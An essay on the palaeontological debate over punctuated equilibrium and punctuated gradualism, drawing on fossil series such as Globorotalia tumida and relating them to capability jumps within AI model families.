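# Punctuated gradualism and sudden capability jumps within one line of AI models

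## Punctuated equilibrium and the terms of the comparison

Punctuated equilibrium is a theory of how species change over geological time. In *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972), the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed that a species stays much the same for most of its existence, and that most change in form happens in short episodes when a small population splits off and becomes a new species. Punctuated gradualism, a variant from a 1983 study of fossil plankton, also describes long periods of little change interrupted by rapid change, but the species changes without splitting. Either pattern might describe the sudden capability gains that some lines of AI models seem to show, but the two would have quite different implications.

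Suppose a developer releases five AI models under one name over two years. On a fixed set of problems, the first four score 20%, 22%, 21% and 23%, and the fifth scores 70%. The scores follow a punctuated pattern, but they are not enough to tell which theory fits, if either does. The developer may have continued training the same network and replaced the fourth model with the fifth, in which case one line changed fast without splitting. The fifth may instead have begun a new line while the developer kept improving the old one beside it, which is branching. Or the early models may have been improving steadily at something the problems do not measure, in which case there was no standstill. Palaeontologists have argued about the fossil versions of these possibilities for half a century, and much of the argument has been about what the terms mean.

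### Tempo and mode

A lineage is a line of ancestors and descendants. A trait is any measurable feature of its members, such as the width of a shell. Palaeontologists measure the trait in fossils from successive layers of rock and take the average for each layer, which gives them a time series. Stasis is a long stretch of that series in which the average fluctuates but shows little or no net change.

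A lineage branches when it splits into two that exist side by side, which is called cladogenesis. Change within a lineage that does not split is called unbranched change, or anagenesis. Unbranched change can be large enough that palaeontologists give the later fossils a new species name, even though the two "species" are the earlier and later parts of one line.

Tempo and mode are separate properties of any burst of evolution. Tempo is how fast the change went, and mode is whether the lineage split. Many palaeontologists also use "mode" for the shape of the curve, such as stasis or a steady trend, but here it refers only to splitting. In *Approaches to Macroevolution*, David Jablonski (2017) combines tempo and mode in a four-cell table and notes that the fossil record contains examples of all four combinations.

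| | The lineage does not split | The lineage splits |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow, steady change** | Phyletic gradualism | Gradual divergence of two lineages after a split |
| **Long stasis, then rapid change** | Punctuated gradualism, also called punctuated anagenesis | Punctuated equilibrium |

Punctuated equilibrium and phyletic gradualism, the view it was proposed to challenge, are in opposite corners of the table because they differ in both tempo and mode. Fast change alone is therefore poor evidence for punctuated equilibrium, since change is also fast in the bottom left cell. Jablonski complains that the term has become a label for sudden change in any system, from linguistics to education policy, and wants it used only in its original sense. Writers on technology have used it just as loosely.

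### The 1972 argument

Darwin expected species to change by small steps and was troubled that the rocks so seldom showed them. The answer in the *Origin of Species* was that the geological record is extremely imperfect and that most of the intermediate forms have perished. Eldredge and Gould thought that palaeontology had inherited this answer together with a picture of how species arise, one that its holders rarely spelled out. They named the picture phyletic gradualism and ascribed four tenets to it:

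1. A new species comes about when an ancestral population turns into a modified one.
2. The change is slow and even.
3. It takes in large numbers of individuals, usually the entire ancestral population.
4. It happens across all or much of the ancestor's geographic range.

If all that is true, a complete set of rocks should hold a long chain of intermediates, and any gap in the chain means that rock is missing. Eldredge and Gould objected that this belief is almost impossible to disprove. They gave the example of *Pelicaria*, a group of fossil snails in which the palaeontologist Neef had found an apparent leap. Neef had no evidence from rock type or geography to show whether the leap was real or the record was incomplete, but still judged it likely that sediment had stopped accumulating for a while.

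Eldredge and Gould took their own picture from biologists who study living animals. By 1972 most of those biologists held that new species arise by geographic isolation (allopatric speciation), and Eldredge and Gould asked what fossil record that process would leave. A small population becomes isolated at the edge of its species' range. It no longer interbreeds with the rest of the species, and it adapts quickly to conditions unlike those at the centre. Most of the divergence happens early, while the population is still small. If the two groups can no longer interbreed when they meet again, they are separate species. The new species may then spread, sometimes into its ancestor's territory, and from then on it changes as little as its ancestor did.

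A palaeontologist digging in the ancestor's territory would therefore find the new species appearing suddenly and fully formed. This break in the fossil record would reflect a real event, the new species' migration into the area. The species would have evolved in a small, distant place that palaeontologists had probably never sampled.

"Quickly" here is relative to how long a species lasts. Yacobucci, Schopf and Goldsmith (2025), in *Taking the temperature of punctuated equilibrium on its semicentennial*, put the origin of a species at typically no more than 1% to 10% of the time it exists. For a species that lasts five million years, that is 50,000 to 500,000 years, which is ample time for ordinary natural selection. They also asked 122 people, mostly professional palaeontologists and evolutionary biologists, whether they agreed with fourteen statements about the theory, half of them wrong.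 Some held the common misconception that the theory means change within a few generations. The sample was small and recruited largely through social media and personal contacts, so it gives no firm rate of error, but it suggests that even specialists do not share one understanding of the theory.

Eldredge's trilobites illustrate the argument. *Phacops rana* lived in the seas that covered much of North America in the Middle Devonian, a little under 400 million years ago. The lenses of its eyes are arranged in vertical rows, and the oldest American populations have 18 rows. In one early sample from New York, at the north-eastern edge of the range, some animals have 18 rows, others have a reduced first row, and a few lack that row. All later populations in that region have 17. Inland, the 18-row form survived until the seas withdrew, when it apparently died out. The 17-row form moved in when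 the water returned. A similar episode later reduced the number to 15.

The geography points to two quick changes at the margin, each followed by a spread. The inland rocks alone show 18 rows, then 17, then 15, which could be read as gradual change. Animals with 18 rows and animals with 17 also lived at the same time in different places, which a single unbranched line could not have produced.

It was harder to explain why species should stay unchanged. Eldredge and Gould suggested that a species is a self-regulating system whose genetics and development resist disturbance, and that only a small isolated population can overcome this resistance. Later genetics did not support the large-scale reorganisation of genes that this account needed, and palaeontologists have mostly abandoned it. The biologist Douglas Futuyma proposed a popular replacement. Local populations may change often, but the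 changes are lost when the populations interbreed with their neighbours or die out. A split into separate species stops the interbreeding and so preserves whatever change has already happened. On this account, branching and lasting change appear together in the fossil record even though branching does not cause the change.

The theory makes two claims, and one can be true without the other. The stasis claim is that species mostly change little once they have appeared. The branching claim is that the change that does occur is concentrated at the points where lineages split. Punctuated gradualism requires the stasis claim but not the branching claim. Eldredge and Gould admitted that there was little hard evidence on how common stasis was, and that their picture was as much a preconception as the one they wanted to replace.

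### How common is stasis?

For two decades, reviewers read much the same fossil studies and disagreed about whether punctuated equilibrium was dominant or rare. They were comparing verbal descriptions and had no agreed way to settle a disagreement until statistical methods gave them one.

The methods start from three simple models of a time series. In the stasis model, each layer's average is a fixed value plus independent noise. In an unbiased random walk, each average is the previous one plus a random step, and the steps average zero. In a directional trend, the steps have a nonzero average, so the series tends to move in one direction. The random walk was an important addition because neither side in 1972 had allowed for the possibility that a trait could move far from its starting value through random steps alone.

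Early tests checked only for departures from a random walk, and they were too weak to detect them very often. Since 2006 palaeontologists have instead fitted all the models to each series and compared them by a score called the Akaike information criterion. In its basic form the score is 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and *L* is the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. The model with the lowest score is preferred, so a more complicated model must fit the data closely enough to offset the penalty for its extra parameters.

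Two compilations have applied this to fossil lineages. In 2015 Gene Hunt, Melanie Hopkins and Scott Lidgard fitted models to 709 series. Stasis throughout best described 38% of them, and a directional trend best described 9%. The remaining 53% were best described by random walks or by more complex models, such as two periods of stasis with a jump between them. In 2016 Kjetil Voje did a similar analysis of 450 series, some of them also in the first set, and found that stasis best described 34%, trends 12% and random walks 54%.

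These results count against phyletic gradualism. Sustained trends are uncommon even in the published record, and they are probably rarer in nature, because researchers prefer to study lineages that seem to be changing. Stasis is several times as common, but it is the best description of only a little over a third of the series, which few people would call dominance. The figure rises to 63% in the larger compilation if one includes every series with stasis in at least part of its span. Stasis is also less often the best description of longer series.

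Nearly all these analyses cover one trait at a time, and different traits of the same lineage often follow different models. A shell's width can stay the same for a million years while the number of ribs increases. A finding that a lineage was in stasis therefore means only that the measured traits showed no net change.

A single cause may explain the whole mixture of patterns. Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard also simulated traits that simply followed a long-term temperature curve, and got stasis, random walks and trends in proportions very similar to those in the fossils. If species mostly adapt to their environment, conditions that swing back and forth will produce stasis, conditions that wander will produce random walks, and trends will be rare because few environments shift steadily in one direction for hundreds of thousands of years.

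Defenders of the theory think the compilations undercount stasis. Lieberman and Strotz (2025), in *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023*, point out that the original idea required only that the oldest and youngest members of a species be statistically indistinguishable, not that the average hold steady with tidy noise around it. A series can fit a random walk better than the stasis model and still end up close to where it began, which counts as stasis by the 1972 standard. Voje had accepted that such series could count as stasis, but stressed that their small movements back and forth can add up to more change than a directional lineage undergoes. Voje concluded that a lot of evolution happens without speciation.

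Lieberman and Strotz answer with an analogy from baseball. A runner who moves fifteen feet off first base and returns, three times, has covered ninety feet, the distance to second base, but is still on first.

They have the better case about what the theory means, since it was always about net change. Their review also gathers a good deal of supporting evidence, including the birds and mammals of the Rancho La Brea tar pits in California, nearly all of which kept their form through large swings in climate. But their definition compares only the two ends of a series and ignores everything between them, and when specimens are few or poor, a real difference between the ends may go undetected. They also don't show how many of the random walks finished near their starting point. The share of stasis by the old definition is presumably higher than 38%, but finding out how much higher would take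 another count.

Incomplete rock records can also give a false picture of how traits evolved. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* describes a simulation in which traits evolved by a known mode (stasis, random walk or trend) and were then recorded unevenly in sediment. Neighbouring samples might be less than a thousand years apart, or more than half a million where there was a gap. Stasis could still be recognized in these records, but trends sometimes could not, because steady change looks like a jump when a long gap interrupts it. A few very long gaps mattered more than the overall completeness of the record. The paper also reports that the standard tests often failed to find good support for the correct model, even with no gaps and exceptionally long series.

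That makes a finding of stasis somewhat safer than a finding of sudden change. The same caution applies to any series with long gaps between measurements, including the releases of AI models.

### Does change come with branching?

For a long time, the claim that most change happens at branching rested partly on the argument that if species do not change between splits, their differences must arise when they split. This argument weakened as time series showed that a fair number of unbranched lineages change substantially. Closely related species are also often so alike that they must have changed little when they split. To know where most change occurs, one has to measure change both within lineages and at splits, and compare the two on a family tree.

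Very few people have done so. The most famous example, still used in textbooks, is Alan Cheetham's work on *Metrarabdotos*, a genus of bryozoans (small colonial sea animals). Cheetham and colleagues placed detailed time series on an evolutionary tree and found minor fluctuation within species and much larger differences between them, as the theory predicts. In 2020, however, Voje and two colleagues reanalysed the case and found that the extra burst at speciation depended on decisions about how to handle missing data and whether to combine continuous measurements with traits scored in discrete classes.

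Hunt's 2013 study of *Poseidonamicus*, a deep-sea ostracod (seed shrimp), shows that the measurement is hard even with good material. The study covers 51 populations from 14 lineages. Hunt described each shell by ten landmarks that had little to do with the features used to name the species, which avoids finding bursts of change in the same features that define the species. The statistical model allowed for fluctuation within lineages plus an instantaneous pulse of change at every split, and Hunt used the fitted model to estimate the share of all change that came from the pulses.

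The share of change that came at branching varied with the trait. Along the main axis of shape, which accounted for 25% of the variation, nearly all change came at branching. Along the next axis, which accounted for 17%, almost none did, and for body size, about half did. For everything except the main axis, the margins of error ran from near zero to almost 100%, so even this data set, which was better than most, could not show whether change came mainly at branching or between branchings.

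Studies that infer past change from family trees have a wider scope but rely on more assumptions. *Trophic ecology outweighed intrinsic constraints in shaping skull evolution* examines carnivorous synapsids from the Permian period, which were relatives of mammals' ancestors. A model in which change happens near the points of diversification best fitted the data on shape, size and function. The study suggests that natural selection drove new species apart when they split and then kept them stable. This would produce the pattern of punctuated equilibrium, but with a different reason for the stasis.

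*Convergence in the size and frequency of macroevolutionary peak-shifts* examines 2,408 large shifts among vertebrates, each a move from one well-adapted form towards another. The size of the shifts at first increases with the length of the branch on the evolutionary tree, as expected if change built up steadily, but it soon levels off, and some of the largest shifts lie on some of the shortest branches. This makes it plausible that the shifts coincided with speciation, but it does not rule out gradual change at a different pace on each branch.

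A simpler question is whether new species arise by splitting at all, regardless of how much form changes at the split. The test is whether the ancestor persists. If the older form survives after the newer one appears, the two cannot be successive stages of one line, so the lineage must have branched. The trilobites with 18 and 17 rows of lenses meet this test.

The test also answers an old complaint that the theory is circular. Palaeontologists name fossil species by their form, so they tend to give a new name after any quick change, which then looks as though it came with speciation. If the older and newer forms overlap in time, there were two lineages. A lack of overlap is weaker evidence that there was only one. When the older form vanishes just as the newer one appears, the lineage may have changed without splitting, or the rocks may have failed to preserve the overlap. Poor preservation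 therefore makes change without branching look more common than it was.

One of the theory's two founding examples has failed the test. Besides the trilobites, the 1972 chapter relied on Gould's study of *Poecilozonites*, a Bermudian land snail, over the last 300,000 years. Gould argued that forms with juvenile-looking shells had split off from the main stock four separate times. In 2019 Paul Hearty and Storrs Olson re-examined the snails using better dates for the deposits and found that the ancestors had not persisted. Most of the transitions were unbranched, and body size had followed the area of the islands as sea level rose and fell. There were periods of stasis with rapid change between them but no sign of a split, so the snails belong in the bottom left cell of the table.

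Species that arose by unbranched change appear to be a minority, however. Palaeontologists have applied the criterion to 30 fossil groups containing 497 species, using family trees drawn up for other purposes. Seventeen of the groups are vertebrates, twelve are invertebrates and one consists of radiolarians, which are single-celled plankton. Even with every doubtful case counted as unbranched change, 79% of the species arose by branching.

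Two species from the same time interval may not have coexisted, so a stricter count includes an overlap only if both species cross the same time boundary, both are alive today, or the shape of the tree requires it. The share then falls to 57%. Groups with a high proportion of apparently unbranched origins tended to be ones that fossilise poorly, such as soft-bodied arthropods, as expected if missing overlaps partly explain the pattern.

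These results show more about where species come from than about where change comes from, because a species can split off looking almost exactly like its parent and diverge later. Some splitting also has to happen on any view, because without it extinction would eventually eliminate all the lineages, as Eldredge and Gould observed. The count is therefore strong evidence against a history in which whole species mostly turn into other species, but weaker evidence against slow divergence after a split (the top right cell).

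Supporters reply that the theory never required an unusually large leap when species branch. For them, it is enough that most species arise by splitting and then change little. Critics want measurements of the burst of change at branching. Punctuated equilibrium holds up well under the supporters' definition. Under the critics' definition, the stasis claim has partial support and the branching claim remains open, because very few data sets can test it.

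### The AI terms

Asking the same questions about AI models requires a few more terms. A model family is the series of models that a developer releases under one name. In pretraining, a network learns to predict text, and the result is called the base model. Post-training then trains the base model further for particular tasks, reasoning and conduct. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, saved at one moment. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers can compare models by their benchmark scores, as palaeontologists compare fossils by shell width. Developers can start two separate rounds of training from one checkpoint, and can keep an old checkpoint running for years after its successor appears, so branching and the persistence of an ancestor both have literal counterparts in AI models.

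## Punctuated gradualism: rapid change in a lineage that does not split

Most of the evidence for rapid change without branching comes from planktonic foraminifera, single-celled organisms that drift in the open ocean and build spiral shells of calcite. When they die, their shells sink, and on parts of the deep sea floor they have piled up for millions of years with few interruptions. A palaeontologist who drills a core through that mud can take fifty shells from each of many closely spaced levels, covering the whole history of a species. Eldredge and Gould had argued that the decisive events happened in small, distant populations that nobody had sampled, but with plankton there was some hope of observing the change itself.

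In oceanic microfossils, researchers mostly reported one species slowly turning into another. *Anagenesis or Cladogenesis?* (Hull, Norris and Lewis, 2008) describes these fossils as a long-standing counter-example to the quick branching that palaeontologists usually find in larger fossils. Punctuated gradualism began as a claim about the pace of this unbranched change.

### The *Globorotalia tumida* core

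Malmgren, Berggren and Lohmann (1983) proposed the term "punctuated gradualism" in *Evidence for punctuated gradualism in the Late Neogene Globorotalia tumida lineage*. They studied a section of a core, covering about ten million years, from Deep Sea Drilling Project Site 214 on the Ninetyeast Ridge in the Indian Ocean. The section contains a warm-water lineage whose earlier members are called *Globorotalia plesiotumida* and whose later members, which are still living, are called *G. tumida*.

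The older form evolves into the newer one around the boundary between the Miocene and Pliocene epochs, a little over five million years ago. The three researchers took a sample for every 5,000 to 15,000 years of sediment across that boundary, and about every 200,000 years elsewhere. At the wider spacing, only about three samples would have fallen within the transition, and it would have looked like a jump.

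Each sample held about fifty shells, according to *Transient complex systems in the punctuated phyletic succession* (Henshaw 2005), a self-published draft that reanalyses the data. Malmgren and colleagues measured the outline of each shell in edge view, which shows how inflated and elongated it is, and turned the outlines into numbers by eigenshape analysis. This method finds a small set of standard shapes that, mixed in different proportions, reproduce as much of the variation in the collection as possible. Each shell is then described by a short list of proportions, which can be averaged for every level of the core and plotted against time.

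From 10.4 to 5.6 million years ago, the shape fluctuated slightly with no net change. Over the next 600,000 years, it changed gradually from the *plesiotumida* form to the *tumida* form. It has stayed roughly the same for the five million years since. Based on these dates, the lineage spent about 94% of its recorded history in stasis.

Size may have taken longer to change than shape. Henshaw, who used only the size measurements from the core, describes size tripling over about two million years.

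### Why it did not count as punctuated equilibrium

Neither existing theory fitted this curve. Phyletic gradualism would require slow change throughout, but the lineage showed almost no net change outside one short episode. Malmgren and colleagues also rejected punctuated equilibrium, because the lineage had not branched and the transition had taken too long.

They judged the transition too long by a rule that a punctuation must take less than 1% of the time for which the descendant species exists. *G. tumida* has existed for about 5 million years, so it would have had to form within about 50,000 years. It took 600,000, or about 12% of its existence so far. The species is still alive, so the percentage will keep falling, but it would reach 1% only if the species lasted 60 million years. The transition falls only narrowly outside the looser range from Yacobucci and colleagues, which goes up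 to 10%.

The 1% rule is somewhat arbitrary. Two transitions of identical length would be classified differently if one of the descendants happened to die out early. The lack of branching is the more important reason, because it concerns mode. If *G. tumida* had formed in 40,000 years without a split, it would have passed the 1% test but still belonged in the bottom left cell of the table.

Malmgren and colleagues called the transition gradual because the core seemed to preserve its intermediate stages, even though it was quick compared with what came before and after. They suggested that this pattern might be a common norm for evolution, at least in planktonic foraminifera, and argued for it again in *Species Formation Through Punctuated Gradualism in Planktonic Foraminifera* (*Science*, 1984). One lineage from one site is weak evidence for a norm. Many palaeontologists call the same pattern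 "punctuated anagenesis", but *The biostratigraphic origin of the theory of punctuated equilibria* lists the two terms as separate patterns.

The idea of fast change within a single line predates 1983. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson proposed it, under the name quantum evolution, about three decades before Eldredge and Gould's chapter. As Bicknell, Collins and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evolutionary Transition in the Late Neogene Planktonic Foraminiferal Genus Truncorotalia*, a population leaves one way of life, passes through an unstable stage in which its variation fluctuates, and settles into another, where a new form quickly becomes fixed. The ancestral form does not persist. Simpson put this at one end of a range of unbranched change, with phyletic gradualism at the other, and thought of it mainly as the way large groups such as families and orders arise.

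Simpson's theory includes a cause, the move from one way of life to another, and predicts variation as well as the average. Punctuated gradualism describes only the shape of the curve and the absence of a split. It also requires long stasis before the change, whereas Simpson's unstable population need not have been static beforehand. Because punctuated gradualism does not include a cause, it is easier to test, but we learn less when it passes.

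### Dating the mud

A rate of evolution is an amount of change divided by a length of time. The original study of Site 214 estimated time from depth in the sediment. It treated the core as continuous and assumed that sediment had built up at a constant rate from the late Miocene through the late Pliocene.

MacLeod (1991), in *Punctuated anagenesis and the importance of stratigraphy to paleobiology*, checked this by graphic correlation. The method takes the depths at which various species first or last appear in a core and plots them against the known dates of those events. If sediment built up evenly, the points fall on a straight line. A change of slope means that the rate changed, and a break in the line means a gap. MacLeod used 41 species and other groups of microfossils and got a much less even history:

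| Age (million years ago) | Sediment per thousand years |
|---|---|
| 6.5 to 4.3 | 1.88 cm |
| 4.3 to 2.8 | 3.97 cm |
| 2.8 to 2.0 | A gap or an extremely thin layer |
| 2.0 to the present | 1.36 cm |

Ten metres of core represent about 530,000 years at the first of these rates and about 250,000 at the second. The transition to *G. tumida* falls in the early stretch, where sediment built up slowly and each metre therefore represents more time. Assuming a constant rate would tend to make the change look faster than it was. The gap falls within the long stasis of *G. tumida*, so about a sixth of those five million years has left little or no record.

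Some earlier findings about how much the rate of change during the transition exceeded the rate at other times no longer held under the revised dates. The shells at the bottom of the core differ from those at the top under either set of dates, but the dates affect how concentrated in time the change appears, and the whole case for a burst depends on that.

MacLeod also surveyed similar studies of marine invertebrates and found that evolution often seemed to speed up or slow down when the ocean went through a major physical change. These changes may have driven evolution, but they also alter how fast sediment accumulates, which can make steady evolution look like a burst.

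### Testing for a burst

It was also uncertain whether the curve had three parts at all. In 1987 Fred Bookstein tested the series against a random walk and could not rule one out. If a single random walk can produce the whole curve, the slow and rapid stretches may all come from the same process, with no burst to explain. Henshaw later applied a test devised by Philip Gingerich, which also failed to exclude a random walk. These results provide little evidence, however, because the early tests were so weak.

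Henshaw then used a different test that compared samples at increasing distances from each other. The steps of a random walk add up, so the variance of the difference between two samples grows in proportion to their spacing. In that case the Hurst exponent, as Henshaw defined it, is near 1. For noise around a fixed value, the variance doesn't depend on spacing, and the exponent is near 0. The *G. tumida* size data gave 0.17, well below the range of 0.47 to 1.53 that Henshaw estimated for random walks of the same length.

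Henshaw concluded that the series was not a random walk. That may be right, but the test ignores sampling error. Shells within one sample vary in size by about a third of their average, so an average of fifty shells is uncertain by 4% or 5%. This error behaves like noise around a fixed value and could hide real steps between closely spaced samples. Henshaw also points out that nobody repeated the dense sampling outside the transition, which makes it hard to tell whether the greater variability during the transition was special to that period.

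*Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution* (Gene Hunt, 2006) set out the method for comparing models that the large compilations later used. The method allows for sampling error and defines the three simple models using the time *t* between samples, so the samples need not be evenly spaced. In an unbiased random walk, the change between samples follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²*t*. A directional trend has the same variance but a mean of μ*t*. In stasis, each trait average varies around a fixed mean θ with variance ω, however much time has passed. The random walk has one parameter, and the other two models have two each.

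*Gradual or pulsed evolution* (Hunt 2008) extended the framework to bursts. The method divides a series into non-overlapping segments and fits a separate model to each. If the change was too quick to be sampled, the series has two segments, each in stasis at a different value. If the change was sampled, the series has three segments: stasis, change, stasis. In the slides *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, Hunt counts five parameters for the two-segment version and eight for the three-segment version, because the dates at which one model replaces another are also parameters.

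With so many parameters, a model can fit almost anything. The Akaike information criterion penalises extra parameters, but too lightly when there are few samples. Hunt therefore used a corrected form:

AICc = 2*k* − 2 ln *L* + 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1)

The first two terms are the basic score, in which *k* is the number of parameters. The last term is a correction that shrinks as the number of samples, *n*, grows. In a series of 25 samples, the total penalty is about 2.2 points for a model with one parameter and 25 points for one with eight. With 95 samples, the number Henshaw gives for the *G. tumida* size series, the penalty for eight parameters drops to about 17.7 points. A burst in a short series therefore has to be very marked before the score favours it, which also matters for AI scores.

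In Hunt's analysis, the best-supported model for *Globorotalia* had two periods of stasis separated by a period of faster change, as Malmgren and colleagues had described. During the transition the shape changed in larger steps, but the steps had no inherent tendency to go in one direction. A random walk can still end up far from its start. After 100 steps of equal size in random directions, the typical distance is ten steps. The lineage then stabilised with a different shape. The result supports "punctuated" better than "gradualism", if "gradualism" means steady progress towards the new form.

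Hunt's models take the sample dates as given, so any dating errors would carry over into the result. But the comparison clearly improves on the earlier argument because it tests a burst directly against the alternatives.

The same method was much less decisive for *Flexicalymene*, a trilobite. John Cisne and colleagues had reported in 1980 that the number of rings in its tail changed in a pulse, and Jeffrey Levinton later cited the same series as an example of gradual change. Hunt's comparison came out as follows:

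| Model | Parameters | AICc | Akaike weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation too quick to sample | 4 | 7.42 | 0.505 |
| Unbiased random walk | 1 | 8.01 | 0.375 |
| Directional change | 2 | 10.31 | 0.119 |
| Stasis throughout | 2 | 49.48 | 0.000 |

The Akaike weight is a model's share of the total support. It is calculated by raising *e* to minus half the difference between the model's score and the best score, then dividing by the sum of these values for all the models. The random walk is 0.59 points behind the punctuation model, so its value before division is 0.74, compared with 1 for punctuation. Punctuation therefore has only about a third more support. Stasis throughout can be ruled out, but both a burst and a random walk remain plausible.

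A finding of undirected change also does not rule out natural selection. Hunt's slides include a series of about 5,000 fossil stickleback from an ancient lake whose yearly layers allowed a resolution of 250 years. The fish lost much of their armour, and independent evidence showed that selection had favoured the loss, but repeated tests had found no directionality. Those tests were for a steady trend, which selection towards a new optimum does not produce. Instead, the population changes quickly at first, slows as it nears the optimum and then fluctuates around it. When Hunt and two colleagues fitted a model of that process, the data conclusively favoured it over a random walk, with an Akaike weight above 0.99.

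Selection was weak, with fitness differences of at most a few per cent. Hunt notes that at a coarser resolution the whole episode would look like a punctuation too quick to sample. Ordinary selection can therefore produce a burst of change followed by stasis, without a split to trigger it. The example is imperfect because the fish had colonised the lake from elsewhere. The lake held a single line, but the population the colonists left behind may have continued unchanged.

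### A third form

All these analyses assumed that the shells in each sample belonged to one population. If they did not, an average can be badly misleading. Suppose that one form is 10 units wide and another is 14, and that neither changes. If the wider form makes up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of five successive samples, the averages are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. A plot of these averages would look like smooth evolution, even though only the mixture changed.

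Hull and her colleagues reexamined the *G. tumida* transition using a more powerful way of comparing outlines. They placed points along the edge of each shell and used thin-plate splines, which measure how much one outline must bend to match another. They reported that this method separated sister species of planktonic foraminifera by shape for the first time. They suggested that marine microfossil lineages might seem not to branch only because the older techniques were too weak to detect the splits.

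The full study, Hull and Norris's *Evidence for abrupt speciation in a classic case of gradual evolution* (2009), found a third form that earlier analyses had missed. It differs from *G. plesiotumida* in shape and in the direction its shell coils, and it dominated the group for 414,000 years, just before *G. tumida* appeared. The first population of *G. tumida* then evolved within 44,000 years. Hull and Norris concluded that *G. tumida* had probably arisen by branching.

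If they are right, the lineage split, and 44,000 years is about 0.9% of 5 million, just inside the 1% limit. Both of the original reasons for a new category would then disappear, and the best-known case of punctuated gradualism would be an ordinary case of punctuated equilibrium. This would also help explain why the transition had looked slow, because the third form was dominant for about two-thirds as long as the 600,000 years that Malmgren and colleagues had measured. A mixture of forms whose proportions shifted back and forth might also produce the volatile, undirected averages that Hunt's model identified, though nobody appears to have tested that.

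The evidence for the third form is stronger than the evidence for branching. Hull and Norris call the evidence for the third form compelling, but say only that the shapes and the order of appearance together suggest a split. The evidence for a split was described as "nuanced" in the conference abstract from the year before. A sequence in which *G. plesiotumida* is replaced by a third form and then by *G. tumida* is, by itself, also consistent with a single line that changed quickly twice. The best evidence against a single line would be clear persistence of the immediate ancestor alongside *G. tumida*.

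Such persistence is sometimes visible in plankton. Hans Thierstein and colleagues documented the origin of another species in the same genus, *G. truncatulinoides*, at two sites far apart in the South Pacific. Ancestor and descendant lived side by side throughout, so the lineage certainly branched. The process took about 500,000 years, nearly as long as the disputed transition, so a slow change is poor evidence that a lineage did not split.

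### Replacement that looks like transformation

The third form's coiling direction relates to an older puzzle about foraminifera, whose shells coil either clockwise or anticlockwise. The prevailing direction in a species sometimes reverses. In the 1950s researchers noticed this in *Neogloboquadrina pachyderma* shells from North Atlantic cores, which were mostly anticlockwise in cold periods and clockwise in warm ones. They at first thought that temperature decided which way a shell coiled. But the shells came from two populations, one on each side of the polar front. The reversals occurred because the front moved back and forth over the drilling sites, not because either population evolved. The two differ so much genetically that biologists now treat the clockwise form as a separate species.

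Moving water cannot explain reversals that happened everywhere at once. *Flipping plankton* (Wade, Pearson and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from the last 56 million years in which the coiling direction flipped worldwide within a few thousand years or less. A study of nine sites in different oceans and climates found that one lineage, *Globorotalia scitula*, went from mixed to anticlockwise coiling 15.14 million years ago and from anticlockwise to clockwise 10.02 million years ago. The tropical species *Pulleniatina obliquiloculata* flipped several times and has stayed clockwise since about 860,000 years ago. *Coiling directions in the planktonic foraminifer Pulleniatina* (Pearson and Penny, 2021) had already examined its record in detail.

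Wade and colleagues suspect that these changes were population sweeps. On this account, a species of plankton is a cluster of variants that look alike, mostly breed among themselves and prefer slightly different waters. Occasionally one variant gains an advantage across the whole ocean and replaces the others, much as new variants of the Covid-19 virus replaced old ones. The replacement is usually invisible in the fossils because the new variant has the same shape as the old ones. It can be seen only if the new variant coils in the opposite direction.

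A sweep of this kind involves branching, since the variants coexisted before one replaced the others. A plot of any trait shows a single line because the other branches died out. A single population that changed without branching could produce the same plot.

The main support comes from living species, several of which contain hidden genetic variants with their own habitats and coiling preferences. In some *Pulleniatina* samples, the clockwise and anticlockwise shells also differ chemically, which suggests that they lived at different depths or in different seasons. But this is still an inference, because nobody can now examine those populations' genes. The two kinds of *Pulleniatina* shell were also indistinguishable in size and shape, so the sweeps would have changed little apart from coiling. Replacement could explain a change like the one in *G. tumida* only if the competing variants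 already differed in form. Hull and Norris's third form did differ, so replacement is a serious possibility in that case.

Another lineage, *Fohsella*, shows that studying a single trait can miss a lot of change. Micropalaeontologists long treated it as a model of phyletic gradualism, and the outline of its shell does follow a nearly unbroken trend. But according to *What is gradualism?* (1996), isotopes in the shells show that the organisms began reproducing at a different depth, and that at least one new species arose during the trend without showing in the outline. *The Fohsella chronocline in middle Miocene sediments from the Ontong Java Plateau* reports that the shells also went from an even mixture of coiling directions to about 75% clockwise, and soon afterwards to about 96% anticlockwise, with each shift taking less than 5,000 years.

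The comparison with AI has the same difficulty, because a developer can release a separately trained network under an old product name, and no one could tell from the scores alone.

### Other candidates

Evidence for punctuated gradualism extends beyond *G. tumida*. A 2019 re-examination of Gould's Bermudian snails found stasis and rapid change, with no sign that the ancestors persisted. Large changes also occur in other series that palaeontologists regard as unbranched, such as the shell width of the land snail *Mandarina* and the height of the hyaline (glassy) area in the diatom *Rhizosolenia praebergonii*. Change in such series need not come in a burst, and when it does, the rest of the pattern may be missing. Hunt found that the radiolarian *Pseudocubus vema* increased in size in a single pulse but later began a random walk rather than simply returning to stasis.

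The study of *Truncorotalia* by Bicknell and colleagues, which used modern methods, is perhaps the closest parallel to the 1983 work. They measured 1,459 shells, 5.9 to 4.5 million years old, from a site in the south-west Pacific. The main axis of shape, which describes how inflated the shell is, jumps between samples dated 5.22 and 5.13 million years ago. Variation falls by about half at the same point. Of nine models, a random walk followed by stasis fit this axis best by a wide margin, with an Akaike weight of 0.916, compared with 0.012 for a trend throughout.

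That is strong evidence against steady change, but this axis follows a random walk before the jump, so it lacks the long stasis that punctuated gradualism requires. The next axis does show stasis on both sides of a shift, though its weight of 0.512 is much less decisive. Bicknell and colleagues lean towards Simpson's quantum evolution, because the older form was unusually variable just before the change and the new one was tightly constrained after it.

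They also looked for signs of two populations in each sample and found none. Shells of the newer type made up at most 13% of any sample before the shift and about 27% to 68% afterwards. This counts against a simple mixture, although, as *G. tumida* shows, such a check can only find forms that the measurements can separate. Other researchers have recorded the newer species as early as 5.7 million years ago. If that record is correct, the two forms coexisted for a long time and the older one simply died out.

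The jump also falls exactly where the samples switch from one drill hole to another, and just after an interval with almost no normal shells. The holes are less than ten metres apart, and Bicknell and colleagues think it unlikely that the switch created the jump, but they recommend a study at a different site.

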